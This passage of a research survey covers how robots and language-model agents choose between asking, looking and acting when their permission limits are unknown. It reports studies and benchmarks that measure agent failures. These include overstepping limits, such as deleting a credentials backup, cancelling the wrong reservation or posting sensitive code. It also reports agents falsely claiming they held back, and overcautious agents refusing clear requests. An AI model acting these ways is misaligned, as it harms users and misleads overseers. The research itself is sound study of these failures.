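The compromise can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are free with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A safe policy exists with probability only 17%, and the quickest way to prove that none exists is to ask about features 2 and 3. The set-cover heuristic starts with feature 1 because it scores 0.55 and the others score 0.50. The answer is usually "yes", so the agent still has to ask about feature 2 and nearly always feature 3. The heuristic needs 2.71 questions on average, compared with 2.09 for asking about features 2 and 3 first.

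The second score, the inverse coverage ratio, estimates how many more questions each outcome will take. If a single question can be expected to cover at most half an IIS, and four remain, the robot needs at least eight more questions to cover them all, since later questions will do no better. Zhang and colleagues weight this estimate by the probability that a safe policy exists, do the same for the routes, and add the two:

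$$ICR = \frac{P(\text{safe})\,|S_{IIS}|}{\max_{\varphi}\, p_F(\varphi)\, n_{IIS}(\varphi)} + \frac{P(\text{none})\,|S_{rel}|}{\max_{\varphi}\, p_L(\varphi)\, n_{rel}(\varphi)}$$

For each feature, the robot calculates this after a "yes" and after a "no", weights the two results by their probabilities, and asks about the feature with the lowest average. In the example, that is 1.21 for feature 2 and 3.33 for feature 1, so it asks about feature 2 and achieves the average of 2.09. The figures are only rough forecasts. After asking about feature 1, the robot would need 1.71 more questions, about half the estimate. The estimate can be too high because it adds up lower bounds on the number of questions, and their sum isn't itself a lower bound. Calculating $P(\text{safe})$ also requires going through every combination of answers still possible.

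### Tests on random carpets

Zhang and colleagues tested both heuristics on a 6-by-6 grid of carpets like the one in their 2018 experiments, with five random walls added. They used 10, 12 and 14 carpets, drew each carpet's probability of being free at random between 0 and 1, and ran 200 trials for each setting.

For comparison, they computed the best possible order of questions exactly. Each relevant feature can be unknown, free or locked, so 14 features give up to $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, states of knowledge. The exact computation took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Both heuristics came close to the optimum with much less computation. The inverse coverage ratio came closer than the set-cover heuristic but took slightly more computation. Both heuristics also beat the simpler strategies, including asking about the most likely route.

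The second experiment kept 14 carpets but drew the probabilities from narrower ranges, from 0–0.5 up to 0.5–1. A robot that looked only at IISs did well when most carpets were probably free, and one that looked only at routes did well when most were probably locked. Asking whatever would most change the probability of a safe policy had nearly matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment, but it did much worse in some of these ranges. The two main heuristics stayed close to the optimum in every range.

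A 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls was too large for exact calculation, so the robot listed routes and IISs for at most five seconds, chose its question from the incomplete lists, and used the linear programme to decide when to stop. The inverse coverage ratio again did best, this time measured against an oracle that knew all the owner's limits and asked only the questions needed to prove the outcome.

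No real strategy can be expected to match that oracle. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) shows why with an example. Translated to the robot, the example has 100 routes that each need permission for one feature, and the chances that these features are free are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The oracle needs just under two questions on average, because it can usually ask about a free feature first. A robot that doesn't know the answers does best by starting with the features most likely to be free, which takes about 5.2 questions on average.

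In all these experiments, the robot was given the true probabilities, and a program that never made mistakes answered its questions. The results show that the scores approximate the best order of questions well, but not how many questions a robot with only rough estimates of those probabilities would ask a real owner.

### The same problem in another field

The robot's task is a standard problem in computer science under another name. Write $x_\varphi = 1$ if feature $\varphi$ is free and 0 if it is locked. A safe policy exists exactly when this formula equals 1:

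$$f(x) = \bigvee_{\Phi \in S_{rel}} \; \bigwedge_{\varphi \in \Phi} x_\varphi$$

The formula is true when at least one route has only free features. It is monotone, since freeing another feature can never make a safe route unsafe. The IISs give an equivalent way to write it, as a list of conditions that must all hold, each requiring at least one free feature from one IIS. In the first example, the two forms are "(1 and 2) or (1 and 3)" and "1 and (2 or 3)".

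Deshpande and colleagues study stochastic Boolean function evaluation, the problem of finding the value of a formula when each input is independently 1 with a known probability and checking an input has a cost. For example, a doctor might order tests one at a time until they show whether a patient has a disease. Zhang and colleagues do not cite this work, but their problem is exactly this one with the same cost for every question. Since the formula is monotone, the robot can't learn that a safe policy exists without learning which one it is.

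The simplest cases have exact solutions. When there is only one route, the robot should ask first about the feature most likely to be locked. If one feature is free with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.9, this order takes 1.5 questions on average, and the reverse order takes 1.9. The strategy of checking the likeliest route uses the worse order here, because it starts with the feature most likely to be free. Starting with that feature is right when there are several routes and each needs only one permission. An efficient exact method also exists for routes that share no features.

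Most buildings will have overlapping routes, and for these Deshpande and colleagues use an approximation. The robot keeps a score, which is the number of routes not yet blocked multiplied by the number of IISs not yet covered. With $d$ routes and $k$ IISs, the score starts at $k \times d$. At each step the robot asks the question with the largest expected reduction in the score per unit of cost. It can stop when either number reaches zero, which makes the score zero.

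This turns out to be the set-cover heuristic. If the owner frees a feature, the score falls by $|S_{rel}| \times n_{IIS}$, and if she locks it, the score falls by $|S_{IIS}| \times n_{rel}$. The expected fall is therefore

$$|S_{rel}|\,|S_{IIS}|\; h_{SC}(\varphi)$$

The first two factors are the same for every feature, so both methods rank the features identically when all questions cost the same. In the first example, the score starts at 4, and asking about feature 1 reduces it by an average of 4 × 0.75 = 3.

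Zhang and colleagues left a performance bound for their heuristic to future work. The 2013 paper had already shown that, with the set-cover heuristic, the average number of questions is at most $\ln(kd) + 1$ times the best possible average. That bound relies on a theorem by Golovin and Krause, and in 2017 other researchers found an error in the theorem's proof. *A Tight Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021) proved the bound for independent items and, for whole-number scores, improved it slightly to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/kd$.

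An earlier algorithm by Kaplan and colleagues has a similar bound, which is stronger in that it holds even in comparison with the oracle. But Deshpande and colleagues describe it as covering only monotone formulas with equal costs in which every input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot's formula is monotone and its questions have equal costs, so the bound applies if every unknown feature has an even chance of being free. It doesn't apply to the building, where the door is 99% likely to be free.

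The newer bound depends on conditions too. The robot needs complete lists of routes and the correct IISs, so the bound does not cover the printed formula or the lists that the robot cut off after five seconds on the large grid. It also does not cover the inverse coverage ratio, which did better in the tests.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the example with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it allows the set-cover heuristic to ask 2.08 times as many questions as the best order, but the heuristic actually asks 1.30 times as many. Suppose instead that there are ten routes that each need two permissions and have no features in common. An IIS takes one feature from each route, so there are $2^{10}$, or 1024, IISs, and the bound is 9.8 times the best possible average. But there are only 20 features, and any proof takes at least two questions, so even asking in a random order could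 never take more than ten times as many questions as the best order. Deshpande and colleagues prove that no other scoring function with these properties would help much in such cases.

Their version, unlike Zhang and colleagues', allows some questions to take more effort to ask than others. For example, a robot might have to phone a colleague to ask about the door but be able to ask the owner in the room about the carpet. It then divides each feature's expected progress by the effort of asking about it, and the bound still holds.

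An owner may also prefer to answer several questions in one message. In the example with features 1, 2 and 3, the robot would have to ask about all three to be sure of settling the matter in one message, compared with an average of 1.7 questions when it asks one at a time. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) studies how many more items (here, questions) an algorithm needs when it can adapt its choices in only $r$ rounds. In the worst case, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about $Q^{1/r}$ times as many as when it adapts freely, where $Q$ is the starting score. With a starting score of 10,000, that is about 100 times as many for two rounds and 10 times as many for four. The increase will be far smaller for a robot with few relevant features, since it can never ask more questions than it has features.

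### Where the probabilities would come from

Zhang and colleagues don't say how the robot would find out how likely each feature is to be free. A wrong guess affects only the number of questions, because the robot still needs permission for every change. In the small example, a wrong guess adds about half a question on average.

| True chance that 1, 2 and 3 are free | Average if the robot asks about 1 first | Average if it asks about 2 and 3 first |
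|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.70 | 2.24 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.71 | 2.09 |

If the robot has no idea how likely each feature is to be locked, it could give every feature a probability of one half. That satisfies the conditions for Kaplan and colleagues' bound, but the bound would then describe hypothetical owners who decide at random with even odds. The robot could also avoid probabilities altogether. Minimising the largest possible number of questions doesn't help in the example, because the worst case is three whichever feature the robot asks about first. Deshpande and colleagues mention another criterion, minimising the worst ratio between the questions asked and the fewest that would have proved the result. By that measure the robot should start with feature 1, which keeps the ratio at 1.5 or below. If it starts with feature 2, the ratio can reach 2 or more, because feature 1 might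 be locked, and then asking about it alone would have been enough.

Demonstrations, where they exist, are a better source of probabilities, because constraint inference can produce one for each limit. The agent in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* learns about side effects from user feedback, and a designer could also turn records of that feedback into probabilities. Both sources provide the least information about things people rarely touch, which may be what the robot needs to ask about.

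Even with good probabilities, the robot will ask the owner questions with obvious answers. If the only route changes 20 features, each 99% likely to be free to change, the robot will ask about 18 questions on average, and the owner will answer "yes" to nearly all of them. This is another reason for somebody to list harmless changes in advance.

The performance bound depends on the assumption that features are independent, which the 2018 method also makes. This assumption is harder to defend than any particular number. Suppose boxes b1 and b2 are each 10% likely to be locked, and either both are locked or neither is. Before any questions, there is a 10% chance that asking about b2 will rule out the routes that need it. If the agent first learns that b1 is locked, that chance rises to 100%. The expected progress from asking about b2 has therefore increased, which adaptive submodularity does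 not allow.

Even when correlated answers keep that property, the guarantee is weaker. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) constructs cases with shared hidden causes in which always asking the most promising question exceeds the bound for independent items by a factor of at least 1.3. The best general guarantee the paper reports is four times that bound.

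A robot could allow for correlations by starting from a record of complete answers from, say, 200 earlier owners. Deshpande and colleagues describe algorithms that use such a sample without assuming independence and come within a factor of the optimum proportional to the logarithm of the sample size. If each earlier owner gave the same answer for both boxes, the resulting plan would ask about one box and infer the other. That inference doesn't count as permission under the strict rule, so the robot can use the sample only to choose the order of its questions.

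## How should a language-model agent choose between looking, asking and acting?

Zhang and colleagues' methods for choosing a question start from a list of features and a model of which actions change them. A language-model agent is given only a request in ordinary language and a set of tools, so it has to work out for itself what it might disturb. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The airline holds two reservations in that name but the agent's search shows only one, so if the agent cancels that one, it may cancel a stranger's flight.

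Unlike a robot that cannot see inside a box, the agent can often look a fact up. Looking takes seconds and doesn't interrupt the user, as a question would.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s. The agent should ask a question $q$ if

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\, V(b_y) - V(b) > c$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current beliefs and $V(b)$ is the value of the best action given those beliefs. Each $y$ is a possible answer, $p(y)$ is its probability, $b_y$ is what the agent would believe after hearing it, and $c$ is the penalty for interrupting the user. The left-hand side is the value of information, meaning how much better the agent expects to do with the answer than without it.

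Suppose cancelling the right reservation is worth 10 points, cancelling the wrong one loses 40, and leaving both alone is worth 0. The agent is 90% sure the reservation it can see is the right one, so cancelling it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points on average. If the user says which reservation she means, the agent will get 10. That is 5 points more, so the agent should ask when the penalty for interrupting her is less than 5 points.

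The same rule applies to lookups. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for asking a question and 0.1 for opening the second reservation, which settles the matter six times in ten, for instance because that flight left last week. Asking straight away is then worth 8 points. Looking first, and asking only if the doubt remains, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 − 0.1 = 9.1 points, and the agent asks the user four times in ten instead of every time.

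Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply the rule to facts that an agent remembers from earlier sessions, such as a shipping address. They note that a check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. They also prove that as a mistake becomes more serious, the best choice moves from going ahead, to checking first, to declining without a check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, a check is right 90% of the time and takes 1 point off the agent's score, and not shipping takes off 10 points. By their formulas, the agent should ship unchecked if a misdelivery would take off less than about 31 points, and check first if it would take off between 31 and 720. Above 720 it should decline without checking, because a reassuring check would still leave a 1.2% chance that the address is wrong, and with that much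 at stake the expected benefit of checking is less than the 1 point it takes off.

They built a gate that reviews each action on this basis and also limits the expected loss and the chance of serious harm. They tested it in a simulation in which an agent that always went ahead caused harm in two-thirds of cases. The gate let through none of the harmful actions and all of the safe ones, and it spent a third less on checks than a fixed rule with the same information. A separate measure of harm fell from 69% to 7%.

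### Letting the model estimate the probabilities

These calculations are easy once the probabilities are available. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) get them from the language model itself. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean, then considers a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possible meaning and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. It asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question has a positive net gain.

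Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information agent on guessing an animal (worth 1 point), diagnosing a patient (worth 10), predicting which flight a traveller would prefer, and shopping from a description with details missing. They compared it with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, followed a prompt to ask when unsure, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. It matched or beat the best of these agents in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they were tuned to each task.

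An agent that stops asking questions when it reaches a confidence threshold doesn't take the stakes into account. In one diagnosis, the confidence-threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and got it right. In one animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the right animal, while the confidence-threshold agent asked seventeen.

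The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In one series of tests, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, against 3.65 for the best rival. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not lose points by asking on average, since it asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the penalty, so the model must have overestimated how much it would learn from the answers. The tests also used a fixed set of possible actions, which a real user's request does not provide.

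REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to working without a list. The model writes its own guesses, in words, about what the user wants and weighs them against the conversation. REVOIR also allows for the chance that the user will correct the agent after it acts. If corrections are easy, the agent can also get information by acting, so it asks only if asking is still worth more than acting.

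One test of REVOIR used ambiguous factual questions. In the other, a simulated household assistant cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

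More reasoning did not make ordinary agents ask more questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort, it still asked very few. They suspect that it spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer.

Allowing for corrections works well when the agent brings a glass of the wrong milk. When it deletes something or cancels a seat on a full flight, a correction comes too late, and the rule leads to the right choice only if somebody has set a high enough penalty for the mistake.

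### When asking costs too much

If the agent is unsure which reservation the user wants cancelled, a hard limit would forbid it from cancelling either one until it knows. The table compares an agent under this limit with one that follows only the value-of-information rule, using the same numbers as above but without the lookup.

| Cost of asking | Value-of-information rule alone | With a hard limit |
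|---|---|---|
| 2 | asks, worth 8 | asks, worth 8 |
| 6 | cancels without asking, worth 5 | asks, worth 4 |
| 12 | cancels without asking, worth 5 | leaves both alone, worth 0 |

In the lower two rows, the first agent cancels a stranger's flight one time in ten. It is following its rule correctly, but the rule lets the user's convenience offset the stranger's loss. A designer who puts a high value on the user's time gets a bolder agent, probably without intending to. The hard limit lowers the score by 1 point per request in the second row and 5 in the third. Raising the 40-point penalty would also stop the cancellations here, but as with the carpet, the right penalty would change with the size of the gain.

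Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, argue that "authorization cannot be only a soft penalty that sufficiently large utility can offset". In their model the agent first discards every action that is not allowed and only then looks for the most valuable one. The allowed actions are

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adm}} = \{\, a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}} : P(\text{severe loss from } a) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

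The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}$ contains the actions that the user has permitted, according to a ledger that records what each permission covers and when it expires. Only verified consent changes the ledger, so a confident guess that the user would not mind is not enough. When the agent does not know whether it has permission, it must not act but may ask. In robotics terms, Tang and colleagues apply the strict rule to permission and a chance constraint to severe harm. They offer this as a way to analyse systems and did not test it.

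An agent can't determine from a ledger how far a permission extends. For example, the user has clearly authorised the agent to cancel a reservation for Sophia Silva, but the agent doesn't know whether that covers the reservation on the screen.

### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues answer this with presupposition theory, the part of linguistics that studies what a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits. A user can also state an assumption outright, as in "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." These assumptions partly replace the missing list of features, because the agent needs to consider only what the request assumes, not everything its actions might disturb.

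Under their look-or-ask standard, an agent may act only if each claim behind the act has reached one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

$$a \text{ is licensed} \iff \text{for every } \varphi \in \Pi(u): \;\; \sigma \subseteq \varphi \;\;\text{or}\;\; \varphi \in Q_a \cap V_a \;\;\text{or}\;\; \varphi \in D_a$$

$\Pi(u)$ is the set of claims behind the instruction $u$, and $\sigma$ is the set of situations that could have produced what the agent has seen. The first condition, $\sigma \subseteq \varphi$, says that the claim $\varphi$ holds in all of those situations, so the agent has seen it to be true. The second is that the agent raised the claim as an open question and the user either settled it in favour of the act or told the agent to go ahead regardless. The third is that the agent told the user about the doubt while the act could still be undone.

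When a search returns one reservation, the agent can conclude that it is the only one if the tool lists every match. If the tool returns only the first match, the agent can't rule out a second reservation, even when none exists, so it has to ask every time.

This standard does not depend on probability. An agent that is 99.9% sure which reservation the user means must still look or ask, however disruptive the interruption is. The standard resembles the strict rule of treating unknown features as locked in this respect, but it lets the agent take a reversible action first and tell the user afterwards. It also does not require the agent to ask if the agent has seen that every claim is true.

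The agent still has to notice the claims, which is the hard part when it has no list. Zhao and colleagues tested only claims that one record fits a description and claims that a record is empty. They did not test claims about ownership or authority. The agent that tried to delete the remote branches made a mistake about ownership, because "clean up old branches" doesn't mention that colleagues might be using them.

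### Why caution alone cannot help

Suppose every lookup available to the agent returns the same results whether one reservation matches or two do. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent is then equally likely to cancel without asking in either case.

The proof goes one move at a time. The agent chooses its first move from the instruction and its standing orders, which are the same in both worlds, so each possible move has the same probability in both. If that move is a lookup, it returns the same result in both worlds, so the agent chooses its second move from the same information. This continues until the agent acts or asks, so the probability that it acts before asking is the same in both worlds.

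If the lookup results differ slightly between the two worlds, the agent's probability of acting can differ by no more than the results do. For example, if the second reservation leaves a trace in one run out of 20, the two probabilities can differ by at most five percentage points.

The same is true of any extra check added to the agent, such as a warning in its prompt or a second model that reviews its actions. The check reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount in both worlds. Suppose one request in 100 has a hidden second match. A warning that halves how often the agent acts on that request also halves how often it acts on the other 99, so it prevents 99 safe actions for each risky one. The only remedies are to ask the user or to give the agent a lookup that shows the difference. A robot has the same problem when it faces two boxes that look identical.

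### Counting a record and showing it

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks like the Sophia Silva request, covering 14 areas of work, and gave each agent a search tool, a tool for opening records and an action it could not undo. They varied how much the search revealed about a second matching record. They tested 36 earlier models and the three newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra). The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

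| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80 | 96–100 |
| Two | The first only | 79 | 93–100 |
| Two | The first, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| Two | The first, with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Two | Both | 20 | 0 |

When there were two records and nothing revealed the second, agents acted about as often as they did with one, as the theorem predicts. The results with the count are more informative, because the count was enough for the agents to know that they should stop. Most of the earlier agents could report the number correctly when asked, yet 23 of the 36 still acted in more than half of their runs.

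Agents could find the second record with one search. Those that opened it before deciding acted in 8.4% of runs, compared with 73.9% for those that did not. Careful agents may be more likely to look, so this comparison doesn't prove that looking made them careful. But when Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it opened the second record in 95% of runs instead of 8%, and its rate of acting fell from 95% to 3%. Reasoning helped here, but in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test it led GPT-5.4-mini to ask fewer questions. One possible explanation is that gpt-oss-120b had a visible clue to follow up, while the ambiguity in the other test was about what the user meant. The three newest models always opened a second record when the search count showed there was one, and then never acted.

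The user's claims also affected whether agents acted. When a user said that a folder was empty but its record showed one item, agents that normally obeyed deleted the folder in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user just asked for the deletion. They evidently took the claim as something to check. But adding "There is only one" to the reservation request, when the search counted two, raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%. GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 79% of runs without that sentence and 5% with it, and its rate of acting rose from 9% to 95%.

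Few agents used the third way of justifying an action. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a reversible version of the action, and those that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about that record in at most half of those runs.

### Changing the prompt and changing the tool

Zhao and colleagues added a short instruction to the agents' standing orders, telling them to act "only within what their words authorize" and to report back and ask if the user's description fitted several records or none, or if a record contradicted the user. Under the count of two, the earlier agents acted 9% of the time, down from 54%.

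Much of this was general reluctance to act. Sixteen of the 36 agents mostly stopped acting, even on a clear request with one matching record. Another seven still acted when one record matched but stopped when two did. When the search returned only the first match, every agent given the instruction acted about as often with two matching records as with one, with rates at most nine percentage points apart.

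A change to the lookup tool worked better. Zhao and colleagues used the retail part of tau-bench, a standard test of agents handling customer requests, and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. The original tool returns whichever customer comes first in the database. When that was the wrong one, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth, because nothing in the result indicated that there was a second customer.

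The researchers then compared four lookups, with a simulated user who knew her street address. The figures are percentages of conversations, averaged over both orders of the two customers where order mattered.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one such customer exists | – | – | 66.0 |
| First match | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
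| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, with street numbers partly hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| No account until the user gives a matching street | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

Showing every match reduced the errors but led agents to read out the other customer's details. Hiding part of each address mostly fixed this, but agents still named the other customer's street in almost two-thirds of conversations when they asked which address was right. The last lookup makes both kinds of error impossible if the user is truthful, so the useful finding is that it did not reduce the number of completed tasks. This lookup gives access to anyone who knows the street, so a real shop would also need to check who is asking.

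Tools that return a single match without a warning that others exist seem to be rare. In a survey of 418 lookup tools, Zhao and colleagues found four clear cases, three of them in test environments. Tools that cut off a longer list without any notice are much more common. Among tools for real services that limit their results, 40% don't indicate that more exist. In most of these cases, the underlying service does provide this information, but the programmer who connected it to the agent left it out.

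### How often agents stop when they should

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could tell when to stop across a wider range of situations, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter, two records that disagree, or a tool that fails partway through. An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and either declines the second or asks about it, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

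The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models did the sound task 80.6% of the time but stopped correctly only 59.1% of the time. Under the value-of-information rule, they should have been more careful where a mistake would do more damage, but they were no better at stopping when the task would have changed something (58.5%) than when it only asked for a report (61.8%).

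The failures varied in seriousness. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but never told the user that something was wrong. In 19.7% it went ahead as if nothing were wrong, and in 2.6% it went ahead and then falsely told the user that it had held back. When the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had already looked and seen the evidence it needed to stop.

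An agent that stops too readily also fails tasks it should complete. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly most often, in 79.0% of the cases that called for it, but completed only 76.5% of the sound tasks. Gemini 3 Flash stopped correctly in 43.6% of cases and completed 91.7% of the sound tasks. If 50 in every 1000 requests called for stopping, Claude Opus 4.7 would handle about 18 more of those 50 correctly than Gemini 3 Flash but fail about 144 more of the other 950, or roughly eight ordinary failures for each extra correct stop. Some of the 144 would be plain mistakes rather than needless refusals, and in some of the 18 Gemini 3 Flash would have stopped without explaining why. The trade may still be worthwhile if the 18 correct stops prevent deleted accounts, but hardly if they prevent badly formatted reports.

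All 17 models are older than the three that never acted on a counted second record, so the best current agents would probably score higher, at least when a tool result shows the problem.

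## How often do today's agents overstep limits nobody wrote down?

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the newest models never cancelled a reservation after a search showed that there were two. Few everyday limits come with such a clear clue, and several teams have tried to measure how often agents overstep without one. Their figures range from 0% to more than 90%, partly because they combine three kinds of failure that need different remedies. Some agents never knew the limit and would benefit from clearer instructions. Others knew it but lost it when software condensed their conversation, which better record-keeping would help prevent. Others knew the limit and overstepped it anyway, and repeating it to them may have no effect.

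### Agents that nobody told

In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live database. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding tools tested deleted the backup.

The researchers built 500 scenarios of this kind and ran them about 7,500 times in total. For each scenario, they listed in advance the actions that count as overstepping, and a program searches the record of commands and files for those actions. They kept a scenario only if an agent could finish the job without overstepping, and if a scripted reckless agent took more of the listed actions than a scripted cautious one.

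They noticed that a paragraph stating what the agent had consent to touch could spoil the test, since the agent could read the limits there instead of working them out. To measure the effect, they ran each of 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with and without that paragraph. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent overstepped.

| Model running in Claude Code | With the statement of scope | Without it |
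|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 15.8 |

Stating the limit made a large difference here, but almost none in the full set of 500 scenarios. A third of those scenarios didn't mention the boundary, a third hinted at it in the project's documentation, and a third said explicitly what was out of scope. With GLM-4.6, the agent overstepped in 14.4%, 12.2% and about 11.8% of runs respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to other things they varied at the same time, such as the wording of the request and the number of distracting files, and they treat the 17.1% as an upper bound from a sensitive group of scenarios. Silence about the limits can explain only a small part of the overstepping in the full set, because agents overstepped almost as often after reading what was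 out of scope.

The choice of tool mattered more than the choice of model. These are the percentages for the full set:

| Tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

OpenHands stops to ask before it continues, while the other three carry on by default. It still completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.9% to 73.5% for the others. The researchers ran the tools without automatic permission checks such as Anthropic's auto mode, so people who keep these checks on would probably see less overstepping.

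A follow-up by the same group casts doubt on the ranking. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four tools with five models each, running each pair 500 times. OpenHands with GLM-5 overstepped most often, in 57.2% of runs, and Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex least often, in 4.8%. With a MiniMax model, OpenHands overstepped about 2.4 times as often as Codex CLI, whereas in the first study it had overstepped far less often. The follow-up used a different set of models, added small nudges towards overstepping to the prompts, and also counted any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked. A tool's habit of asking seems to protect users in some conditions but not in others.

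Qu and colleagues' overall figure, 19.51% of 10,000 runs, also depends on how they sampled scenarios. Their method keeps a running estimate of how often each kind of scenario makes an agent overstep, and gives more runs to the kinds that do so most. This finds failures efficiently but inflates the average.

### Everyday requests on a phone

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested whether models meet unstated requirements outside programming, using 205 scenarios on a simulated phone. They ran 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. A model passed a scenario only if it met every criterion. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro passed the most scenarios, 48.3%, and Google's small Gemma 3n E4B passed the fewest, 4.9%.

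These figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary requests. Many of the criteria concern things the agent should have done. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one each, and the agent fails if it doesn't switch the sound to mono so that both people hear everything. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria on average, so many of its failures were partial. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents could not ask the user anything.

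The 56 scenarios about irreversible actions are the most relevant here, and the best model on those, Claude Opus 4.5, passed half. In 156 runs that met some criteria but not all, agents commonly acted on what they saw first without looking for other available context. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of all scenarios, GPT-5.1 only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

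### One errand in five

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what someone had asked of it. They varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to expand these cases into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and health care. In one task, a programmer asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the answer, but it also uses the programmer's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code.

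The study ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, in three pieces of agent software. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so users could not have told from the results which runs had gone too far.

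More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Individual models moved in opposite directions, with GPT-5.6 Sol improving from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 getting worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. Agents were also not reliably more careful when overstepping would do direct damage. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, the rates were 17.9% with damage and 20.8% without, a difference that could be chance.

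Of the 286 tasks in AuthorizationBench, 118 contain malicious text planted to mislead the agent. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped less often when they met malicious text (17.6% of runs) than when they met an ordinary pressure, such as an approved route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut (23.5%).

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and software. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If each run had carried an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. The same agent therefore tends to make the same mistake on the same task, so developers can learn a good deal about the next run from one test.

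### Why asking and staying within bounds go together

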